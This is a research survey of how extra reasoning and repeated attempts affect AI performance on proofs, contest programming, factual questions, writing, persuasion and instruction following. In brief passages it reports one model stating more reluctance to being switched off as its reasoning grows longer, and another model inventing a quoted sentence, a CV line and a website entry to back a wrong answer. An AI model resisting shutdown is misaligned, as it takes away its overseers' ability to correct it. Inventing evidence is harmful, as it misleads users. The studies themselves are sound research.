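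Serial scaling beat parallel scaling at moderate budgets. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, one long h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Matching that success rate with groups of three attempts cost $202. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than a single attempt. This agrees with the AISI experiment on FrontierMath, where short separate runs overtook one long run only near the cap.

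### Training on the problem itself

At the two larger budgets in the AlphaProof table, the system learns from the problem it is trying to solve. A language model generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove them and updates its network's weights using the results that Lean confirms. It then returns to the original problem with the updated network. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof needed two to three days of it for each of the three problems it solved.

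Hubert and colleagues count this training as inference compute, so their figures for compute per problem include it but leave out the main training that came before. The usual definition of inference compute does not clearly cover or exclude it, because the model changes as it works. It makes sense for an inference cap to include this training, since the developer does it after the problem arrives and in order to solve it. A cap that counted only the tokens in attempts at the original problem would miss nearly all of this compute.

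The boundary between training and inference is still blurred. The network can keep what it learned and use it on related problems, and the system can train for several target problems at once, in which case the compute per problem is an average. The amounts of compute are also large enough to resemble ordinary training. AlphaProof's main reinforcement-learning phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, the same as 160 problems at 500 TPU-days each.

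More training can also replace inference compute. The final version of AlphaProof solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search steps per problem, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more steps. During training, Seed-Prover 1.5's average attempt shortened from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000, while its success rate on training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. A developer under an inference cap could therefore recover some of the lost performance by training more.

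### What test scores are worth in contest programming

Yu and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 IOI, in an experiment that comes close to measuring how much a verifier improves the score. The model wrote 15 programs for each task. In one condition, the model chose which program to submit, and in another, Yu and colleagues took the program that scored best on the official tests. They left out one of the six tasks because the model couldn't use the interface that task requires. The table gives the total score over the other five tasks, averaged over five trials.

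| Method | Points |
|---|---|
| One program | 77.0 |
| 15 programs, model chooses | 93.4 |
| 15 programs, test score chooses | 184.7 |
| Three rounds of five programs, model chooses in each round | 171.7 |
| Three rounds of five programs, human expert chooses in each round | 221.5 |

Choosing among 15 attempts by test score added 108 points to the score for a single program. When the model chose by its own judgement, the gain was 16 points, about 15% of what was possible. On one task, the model's choice scored slightly lower than a single attempt, though the difference is well within the variation between trials.

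This comparison gives an upper bound on the value of tests, because the same tests chose the program and graded it. The bound is plausible for the real contest, since human contestants learn the score of each submission.

The three-round rows used the same token budget for writing programs as the rows with 15 independent programs. With no access to the tests, the model reached 172 points by repeatedly choosing a program and improving it, nearly matching perfect selection from 15 independent programs. When a human expert chose the program in each round, the model reached 222 points, 20% above perfect selection. Selection alone cannot explain that advantage, so the later rounds must have produced programs better than any of the 15 independent ones. Even the best method fell short of the 252 points needed for a bronze medal, though that threshold also covered the task left out here.

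### Too little search or a missing idea

When a system with a perfect verifier fails, we can't tell from the failure alone whether a larger budget would have helped. If the same system later succeeds, that is good evidence that the search was too short. If a different model succeeds with a smaller budget, the first model probably lacked an idea or a skill. Moalla and colleagues' results on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam include both cases. With Claude Opus 4.7, h1 solved 11 problems in one run each and the last one within six attempts, so its initial search on that problem had been too short. With the older Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 7 at a total cost of $1,429, while GPT-5.2 solved all 12 for $565. A larger budget might have turned some of Opus 4.5's failures into successes, but budget was clearly not its main limitation.

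In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the model seems to have failed on Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO because it lacked a necessary idea. Every method failed in all five trials, even when a human expert chose among the candidates. An expert would have recognised a correct proof, so the model evidently never wrote one. The sampling setting kept the answers very similar, however, so the experiment may have repeatedly explored only a few ideas. AlphaProof's failures cluster in a similar way. It solved neither combinatorics problem at the 2024 IMO, and combinatorics remained by far its weakest area after 500 TPU-days per problem.

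Lee and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning narrows the range of approaches a model uses, tested whether variety helps. They collected 469 problems that a model could solve in at least three different ways. They told three small or older models which approach to follow, and compared sets of solutions that were the same size but covered different numbers of approaches. Sets with more approaches did better, both with a perfect verifier and with voting, even though the average quality of a single solution was the same. In a separate test, they trained a model to look for several approaches, and its accuracy improved mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives.

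The distinction between search and ideas is partly one of degree, because a system can also search for ideas. Seed-Prover's heavy setting does this by proposing thousands of possible properties of a problem before committing to any approach. In this setting, the lemmas that were hardest to prove were often the crucial ones. Seed-Prover proved two problems from the 2025 IMO this way, using days of computation on each. A cap on compute could rule out this kind of exploration while still allowing many attempts at a direct proof.

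Some failures have more ordinary causes, which more compute would do little to fix. All 16 of h1's attempts at one open Erdős problem ended because Lean ran out of time, while a rival system built around the same language model solved it. In the system that rewrites complete proofs, 42% of failed checks stopped at a reference to a library file that Lean could not load.

When the cause of a failure is uncertain, a fixed budget per problem is also inefficient, because much of the compute goes to problems the system is unlikely to solve. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) describes a controller that uses failed attempts to estimate how much compute another attempt would take and its likely value. The controller then either continues or restarts with a new way of splitting the problem. On a subset of PutnamBench, it matched the accuracy of a fixed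 number of steps with 28.9% less compute. Allocating compute this way would reduce the loss from a cap on total compute, but the saving is small compared with the hundredfold and thousandfold increases in budget that separated AlphaProof's results.

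## Experiments on closed-book factual questions

To measure how much longer reasoning helps with closed-book questions, Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models on three sets:

- SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 short questions that were hard for the leading models of the time. One asks who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Zhao and colleagues drew 800 of them.
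- FACTS Parametric, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), covers facts that many users ask about. Wikipedia contains every answer, so the models probably met the facts in training, but the developers kept only questions that models still found difficult. The experiment used 600.
- FRAMES has 824 questions that often require combining several facts, such as the one about the Pink Floyd album from the year Picasso died.

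Zhao and colleagues lengthened the reasoning in three ways, depending on the model. Six models, including GPT-5, o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b, have an effort setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of thinking tokens, which ranged from 256 to 4,096. For five small open models, the researchers added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning, up to 12 times, to make it continue.

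Most models were told to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-4o-mini graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and its grades differed from those of human graders on 2 of 300 sampled replies. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the hallucination ratio is the share answered incorrectly. The remaining questions are abstentions, so a model can raise both figures by abstaining less.

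### Accuracy as reasoning gets longer

More reasoning hardly changed the accuracy of most models. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, with almost no difference in accuracy on any of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points while its average reasoning nearly tripled. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort, though their reasoning more than doubled again. The accuracy of the models that received "Wait" went up and down without a trend.

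The Gemini 2.5 models were the clearest exception. Both gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing from 1,024 to 2,048. The 256-token limit often cut off their reasoning, so the gain came largely from letting them finish. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with several of the models on *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), the cleaned version of SimpleQA, and again only Gemini 2.5 Flash improved consistently.

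### Longer reasoning mostly changes how often a model answers

The number of wrong answers changed much more than the number of correct ones. The table gives examples from SimpleQA:

| Model | Reasoning length | Change in hallucination ratio |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | More than 8 times longer | Up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | From 300 to 3,300 tokens | Up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | More than 8 times longer | Up 12 points |
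| GPT-5 | More than 8 times longer | Up 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Budget raised from 256 to 2,048 tokens | Up more than 5 points |
| Grok-3 mini | Low to high effort | Down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | From 530 to 1,580 tokens | Down more than 12 points |

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered wrongly at one reasoning length but not at the other. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort. The two models that improved mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer at high effort, it abstained 93.1% of the time and answered correctly the rest of the time. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained in 88.8% of such cases.

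The 95.0% figure is less striking than it looks because Ma and Hewitt found that gpt-oss-20b answers only about 3.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so nearly all new errors must come from abstentions. On TriviaQA, an easier quiz set, however, *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with and without reasoning and found cases in which reasoning replaced a correct direct answer with a wrong one.

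The prompt also has a strong effect. Without the instruction to abstain when unsure, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave wrong answers to more than 70% of SimpleQA questions and Qwen3-8B to more than 90%, and longer reasoning still did not consistently improve accuracy. In the main experiment, GPT-5 mini's prompt did not mention abstaining, because the model declined more than 80% of questions when given that instruction. Its 15-point rise came under this prompt, although it still left about 37% of questions unanswered at low effort.

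### How a guess gathers support

One SimpleQA question asks what year John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a Fellow of AAAI, an association for artificial intelligence research. The correct answer is 1993. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, leaned towards 2012, then replied that it did not know.

At high effort, the same model first tried 2008 and 2004, then suggested 2005. It then gave supposed evidence for 2005, including a sentence it claimed to have read, a line in Mylopoulos's CV and an entry on the association's website, none of which it could access. Whenever it expressed a doubt, it followed with another invented recollection, until it called itself fairly sure and answered 2005. It had also written early on that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which ruled out the correct year.

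Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias. They also measured where gpt-oss-20b's final wrong answer first appeared in its reasoning. On SimpleQA, this was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort, and the answer recurred more often at high effort. Because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times longer, the wrong answer appeared after roughly three times as many tokens, but much more text followed it.

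The invented details matter because false statements during reasoning make a wrong answer more likely, as Gekhman and colleagues found. Keeping only the attempts whose facts passed a web search check would have raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified modestly, from 27.9% to 31.3%, and that gain depends on the search.

### Voting reduces wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues also tested parallel scaling by taking a majority vote over up to 15 answers from each of five models. Accuracy again stayed about the same for most of them, and the largest gain on SimpleQA was 4 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But this time the hallucination ratio fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, about 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

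Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from abstentions. When voting removed a wrong answer on SimpleQA, the new reply was "I don't know" in 73.9% of cases for GPT-5 mini and 96.7% for Qwen3-8B. This is probably because guesses split the vote. If five attempts return 2004, 2005, 2008 and two abstentions, the abstention wins. Voting therefore made these models abstain more often but hardly improved their accuracy.

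### Cases where longer reasoning does not add errors

Other experiments did not find that wrong answers increase with reasoning length. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to questions about things that do not exist, found that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones. But in the same tests, gpt-oss-20b, the model with the largest increase in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. It also often hit the token limit at medium and high effort, which makes the comparison less reliable.

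*HalluWorld* (2026) tested newer models on artificial worlds in which the correct answers are known exactly. GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8% of the time with reasoning disabled, 5.0% at low and medium effort, and 4.8% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 7.7–8.1% with it. Most of that increase came from questions about causes, where the rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at maximum effort. These tests do not measure recall of stored facts, but they suggest that the effect of reasoning length on errors varies with the model and the kind of question.

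### The same questions with and without search

BrowseComp-Plus is a set of questions about information that is hard to find. One asks for the title of a 1980s animated film whose allegorical theme is discussed in a 2023 article by an author who shares a name with the winner of a certain medal. Zhao and colleagues gave 200 such questions to GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool, varying the reasoning effort in both conditions.

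With search, more compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. The model answered only slightly more of the questions (about 61%, up from 58%), but 87% of its answers were correct, up from 71%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination ratio by more than 10 points.

The model and the questions were the same, so the difference comes from the search tool, which is consistent with the information bound. However, this is a weak test of whether more inference compute improves recall. The questions were hard to answer even with documents, so the model had probably memorized few of the answers, and its accuracy without search was expected to stay flat as compute increased.

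### Gains from turning reasoning on

Every setting in the main experiment had reasoning switched on. Zhao and colleagues also compared six models with no reasoning and with a small amount. To get no reasoning, they turned it off or used a minimal setting that produced no reasoning tokens. With a small amount of reasoning, the average length ranged from about 190 to 1,000 tokens. Each cell shows the percentage without reasoning, then with it.

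| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | FRAMES, correct | FRAMES, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 50.4 → 52.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 |
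| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 |

A few hundred reasoning tokens doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, but a further tenfold increase added little. Some gains from reasoning reflect better recall, and others only a greater tendency to answer. Of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-5 attempted, it got 45% right without reasoning and 74% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 30% of its attempts right without reasoning and 32% with it, so nearly all of its gain came from attempting more questions.

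GPT-5 mini's hallucination ratio fell from 82.4% to 40.6% when reasoning was turned on. It then rose by more than 15 points as the reasoning grew to 3,300 tokens, but stayed well below the level without reasoning. Whether reasoning appears to reduce or increase hallucination in this model therefore depends on whether the comparison is with no reasoning or with shorter reasoning.

Most models gained more on FRAMES than on SimpleQA, as one would expect if reasoning helps to combine facts. The two Qwen3 models gained nothing on SimpleQA but roughly doubled their accuracy on FRAMES. Within SimpleQA Verified, however, Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that questions labelled as multi-step or as needing reasoning benefited more than simple ones. About 90% of that set is single-step, so the complex group was small and its estimates were imprecise.

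Ma and Hewitt measured a similar gain on easier questions. Reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and from 24.6% to 30.7% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. It raised the model's score on the MATH problems from 25.9% to 80.9%. The gains on facts took little compute, since the model's reasoning averaged only 94 tokens. A very small model with 1.5 billion parameters gained less than 1 point on either set of factual questions.

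### Facts that models have stored but cannot recall directly

If reasoning helps a model retrieve stored facts, it should help mostly with questions about those facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, without reasoning, could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, one question may ask where Oasis played its first gig, and another which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

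GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Such models failed to recall 26 to 34% of them without reasoning and 11 to 12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, but only 5 to 20% of those that were not encoded. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gained 20.1 points on facts from rarely viewed pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones.

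The recovery figures are probably somewhat too high. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as recovered if the model fails without reasoning and succeeds with it, but they do not subtract facts that the model gets right only without reasoning. With eight answers per question, some borderline facts will switch by chance. Chance switching is unlikely to explain the large difference between encoded and non-encoded facts, though the encoding test may miss some stored facts.

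These results are consistent with the flat curves on SimpleQA because the questions differ. Calderon and colleagues sampled ordinary Wikipedia pages, and the models had stored many of the facts on them, while SimpleQA's developers sought questions that leading models would get wrong. The study also tested the models only with reasoning off and with a default amount of reasoning, so it does not show whether more reasoning would have recovered the remaining 11 to 12%.

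### Newer models

The 14 models that Zhao and colleagues tested date from 2025. Artificial Analysis has measured the accuracy of newer models at several settings on *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 closed-book questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The figures below come from early 2026.

| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | Highest listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 37.4% | 38.9% | 40.7% |
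| GPT-5.2 | 29.3% | – | 37.7% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 47.1% | – | 55.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.7% | – | – | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.2% | – | – | 46.4% |

GPT-5 made about three quarters of its total gain between minimal and low effort, much as on SimpleQA, and then gained 1.4 and 1.8 points in the next two steps, up to high effort. Zhao and colleagues would have classed these later gains as no consistent trend, because they required more than 2 points at each step. Differences of that size are also hard to detect with 800 questions. The models with flat curves in their study may therefore have made small gains.

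The gains for Gemini 3 Pro (8.8 points from low to high) and GPT-5.2 (6.1 points from medium to its highest setting) are too large to dismiss in this way. Their recall kept improving beyond a modest amount of reasoning, although the accuracy figures do not separate better recall from more frequent answering. The figures also come without token counts, so the number of tokens at which the gains end is unknown.

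Scores barely change between the top effort settings of the newest models. In a September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of questions correctly at its maximum effort and 66% one setting lower. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up, on an index that deducts points for wrong answers. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revision that removed questions most models could already answer, Fable 5.1 scored 68% and 67% at the same two settings. Choosing a better model mattered more than raising the effort setting. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning was more accurate than GPT-5 at high effort.

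## Experiments on open-ended tasks and on tasks where longer reasoning hurts

Essays, business plans and attempts to change someone's mind have no answer key, so readers have to judge them, and readers disagree. In theory, extra attempts should therefore help little, because nobody can reliably pick out the best one. Theory gives no clear prediction about longer reasoning, which might still produce a better plan or a more careful draft.

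### Writing

In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off, using two writing benchmarks graded by a language model and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| HelloBench | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| MATH-500 | 86.8% | 96.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.9% | 67.3% |

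Two pairs of larger models showed a similar contrast, but the models in each pair were trained differently, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of compute.

In mathematics, the models often checked an answer or abandoned an approach, and these steps helped them reach correct answers. In writing, they mostly divided the task into parts and almost never reviewed their work.

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to criticise and revise its drafts while reasoning, and its WritingBench score rose to 83.8, so the benchmark could register an improvement. However, training the model on a judge's ratings without any examples of revision had already raised the score to 78.4, so over half of the gain did not depend on teaching it to revise. Some of the gain may also come from the training and test judges favouring the same kinds of writing.

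### Advice and professional work

AISI's flat HealthBench curve covers only medical advice. The nearest evidence for other professions is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of work from 44 occupations. Its tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average, and the model must produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Experts from the same occupation rank unlabelled results, including one by a human professional.

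OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 both did better on these tasks as reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high. The contrast with writing may arise because much of this work can be partly checked, since it includes calculations and file formats, and the models could run code and search the web.

A change of prompt supports this reading. GPT-5 lost to the human professionals mainly because of formatting errors, such as black squares in more than half of its PDF files. When prompted to check its work and view its files as images, it inspected them in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Patwardhan and colleagues also had a GPT-5 judge pick the best of four attempts, but they widened the model's internet access too, so the gain from that set-up can't be attributed to the extra attempts alone.

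### Summaries

Experiments on summarising have found small effects, some positive and some negative. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) asked five models to list a document's main claims, with evidence for each, before writing a summary. People's summaries beat the models' on faithfulness to the source in 68% of comparisons without this step and 65% with it. The paper reports that asking the models to revise a first draft made the summaries less faithful and less informative, perhaps because the models deleted content they were unsure about. However, it gives a figure of 0.64 for faithfulness after revision. If this is also the human win rate, the models did slightly better after revising, which contradicts the paper's claim about faithfulness.

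Which prompting method looks best can depend on the measure. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) automatically scored summaries for similarity to a reference summary and for faithfulness to the source. Prompting methods that add reasoning steps came closest to the reference when the prompt contained no examples, but plain prompting did better when it contained two. The two kinds of score had a correlation of −0.685 across methods, so a method that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other. Both studies added reasoning through the prompt, which may not have the same effect as a higher effort setting in a model trained to reason.

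### Persuasion

Persuasion can be measured by how much people's opinions change. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had UK adults discuss a political issue with a model and rate their agreement with a statement before and after. In some conversations, the model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn. A reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, then chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

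This form of parallel scaling, in which a reward model selects one of several replies, moved opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale for two open Llama models, but by only 0.6 points on average for commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that extensive training makes a commercial model's replies more alike, so the reward model has less variety to select from. In the Llama models, selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

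Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested how longer reasoning affects persuasion, using language models as the audience. One model tried to talk another out of a correct multiple-choice answer. Turning on the persuader's reasoning, while hiding it from the audience, lowered the success rate by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B. The paper suggests that reasoning can bring conflicting points into the argument. This is plausible when the model has to defend a wrong answer, but it may not apply to political opinions, and models are a poor substitute for people.

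The amount of text a model may send does affect how well it persuades people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models changed opinions more than champion debaters did. Limiting the models to human message lengths and typing speeds reduced the effect by 4.2 points and eliminated their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. It also cut the average message from 294 words to 55 and the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Even the longer messages total only about 2,500 tokens over a typical conversation of six or seven turns, so an inference cap would have to be extremely tight to have this effect.

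### Missing feedback or an insensitive judge

When extra compute barely raises the score on an open-ended task, the model may be unable to identify its better drafts. The drafts may also have improved in ways the judge does not detect.

The persuasion experiment supports the first explanation, because a selector with good training data found better replies that the model would not otherwise have sent. The near absence of checking in Liu and colleagues' writing experiments is also consistent with it.

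Evidence that judges are unreliable is just as easy to find. Experts who compared the same GDPval results agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Suppose that one result in each pair is truly better and that graders make independent mistakes. Two graders who are each right with probability a agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²,

so 71% agreement implies that a is about 82%. The measured win rate then moves by 2a − 1, or about 0.65 points, for every point by which the true win rate moves. For the automated grader, the same reasoning gives about 0.5 points. Random mistakes of this size would shrink a gain by a third to a half, and enough comparisons would still reveal it. A judge that consistently overlooks some quality, such as whether an argument is sound, could hide a gain completely.

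Judges can also perceive improvements that aren't real. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, audience models accepted an argument 46.3% of the time. Attaching the persuader's reasoning raised this to 65.8%, but meaningless padding of the same length raised it to 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion raised it to 70.9%. A language model that grades essays may also favor length.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations. A model writes 16 drafts for each task at a fixed budget. One panel of experts picks the best draft, and the model also picks one. A second panel, which does not know who made each pick, compares each pick with a random draft. The second panel also compares pairs with a planted difference, such as the same report with and without three factual errors.

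- If the second panel misses the planted differences, the judge is the limit.
- If it notices them and prefers the experts' pick but not the model's, better drafts exist and the model cannot identify them.
- If it notices them and prefers neither pick, the extra attempts probably did not produce a better draft.

The second panel is necessary because judges who grade their own choices count their mistakes as improvements. Repeating the test with drafts written at different effort settings would extend it to serial scaling.

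### Following instructions

An insensitive judge cannot explain the results on IFEval, because a program checks the answers. Its 541 prompts set rules such as using no commas or writing exactly 100 words. In *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 13 of 14 models followed these rules less often when told to reason step by step before answering. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 points. On ComplexBench, which combines several dependent instructions, every model did worse with step-by-step reasoning.

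Li and colleagues read the outputs and found that models often broke simple rules, either because they focused on the content and overlooked the rule or because they added a helpful comment that violated it. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) varied the length of reasoning in three models and also found that longer reasoning made them worse at following instructions. The paper suggests that a long chain of reasoning separates the instruction from the answer and weakens the model's attention to the instruction.

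More recent tests with built-in reasoning found smaller and less consistent losses. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, switched reasoning on and off in nine open models without changing the prompt. With reasoning on, the five Qwen3 models lost 0.6 to 3.5 points on IFEval, whereas three of the four Hunyuan models gained 1.5 to 3.3 points and the fourth did not change. Gains and losses on individual prompts partly cancelled out in these averages. In the Qwen3 models, 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse, as did 19% to 24% in the Hunyuan models.

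With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models did 5.3 points better on rules that require planning the whole answer, such as a set number of sections, and 8.5 points worse on rules about exact wording or punctuation. Senthil Kumar sorted the rules after seeing the Qwen3 results, which could have exaggerated the contrast, but the same pattern appeared in all four Hunyuan models. Much of the loss on exact rules came from longer answers, which offer more chances to break a rule. Among answers of similar length, the loss was about 2 points.

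This makes sense because the reasoning comes before the final answer, so it can help a model plan but can't proofread text the model has yet to write. Li and colleagues also had models review their reasoning and their candidate answer. On IFEval, this brought Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 92.1%, DeepSeek-V3 to 88.3% and Qwen2.5-7B to 74.3%, all above their scores without reasoning. On ComplexBench, the same review lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 71.2 to 65.2. Reviewing seems to help when a rule is simple to check, though smaller models such as Llama-3-8B stayed below their original IFEval scores.

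### Tasks built to make longer reasoning fail

Inverse scaling means performance falls as compute rises. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for it in nine reasoning models, using tasks they designed or chose as likely to produce it. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1.

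| Task | What the model must do | What goes wrong with longer reasoning | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | Count two items in a prompt that also contains irrelevant probability statements | Models try to use the irrelevant numbers | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%, R1 from 70% to 30% with five irrelevant statements |
| Misleading Python | The same, with irrelevant program code | Models analyse the code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%, while o3 improved |
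| Grade prediction | Predict a student's grade from 0 to 10 from lifestyle data | Models give less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress | The error of Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini rose by more than 0.05 grade points |
| Zebra puzzles | Work out who has which property from a list of clues | Models test too many hypotheses and doubt sound deductions | Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse in their longest answers |
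| Survival Instinct | Say whether they accept being switched off | Sonnet 4 states more reluctance | Accepting answers from Sonnet 4 fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76% |

Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. They either requested a particular amount of reasoning, or let the model choose, sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length. The second method is weaker evidence because a model may write more when an attempt is going badly, which is also a problem for the AIME comparisons of short and long answers. R1's fall from 70% to 30% appeared only with the second method, while Opus 4's losses on the counting tasks appeared with both. On the zebra puzzles, requesting particular amounts of reasoning gave mixed results, and Opus 4 recovered at the longest lengths.

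Familiar wording can also mislead a model. In one problem, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models started the well-known calculation for the birthday paradox. Adding more irrelevant statements raised o3's accuracy, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

In the grade task, including 8 or 16 example students in the prompt lowered the error for nearly every model and kept it from growing with reasoning length.

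### How often longer reasoning hurts on ordinary tasks

Gema and colleagues found little inverse scaling on standard tests. The models they tested stayed accurate with longer reasoning on four sets of arithmetic problems, one of which includes irrelevant information. There was almost no decline with longer reasoning on tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Results on most of the 15 safety-related tests were flat or noisy.

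All nine of those models date from 2025, as do the ones Senthil Kumar tested, so neither study settles whether the latest models still have these weaknesses. Results for newer models come from other kinds of task. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests models on company data work, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, gaining 1.9 to 11.5 points from high to extra-high. Four other models scored lower after one of their increases, but only by 0.5 to 1.9 points. One of them, Qwen 3.8 Max, sometimes ran out of room in its context window, which longer reasoning fills sooner.

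A model's average score can rise while its results on some tasks get worse. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) gave models four attempts at each of 113 software tasks at several effort settings. At every increase in effort, every model failed all four attempts on at least one task it had solved at least once at the setting below. Between high and extra-high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12, so its total fell from 90 to 85. Luck could explain this drop, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 36% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Even a model with a constant 30% chance of success per attempt solves a task at least once in four attempts 76% of the time, then fails all four of the next set 24% of the time.

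The harm from longer reasoning is clearer when tasks have deadlines. In *LOLPlay* (2026), models play the video game League of Legends in real time, and the game continues while they reason. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high, while its response time more than doubled. No model completed more tasks at high effort than at low. A difference of three tasks is small, but slower responses are an obvious disadvantage in a real-time game.

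Forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point can also lower accuracy. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in accuracy that *When More Thinking Hurts* found on AIME problems, with output becoming repetitive as accuracy falls.

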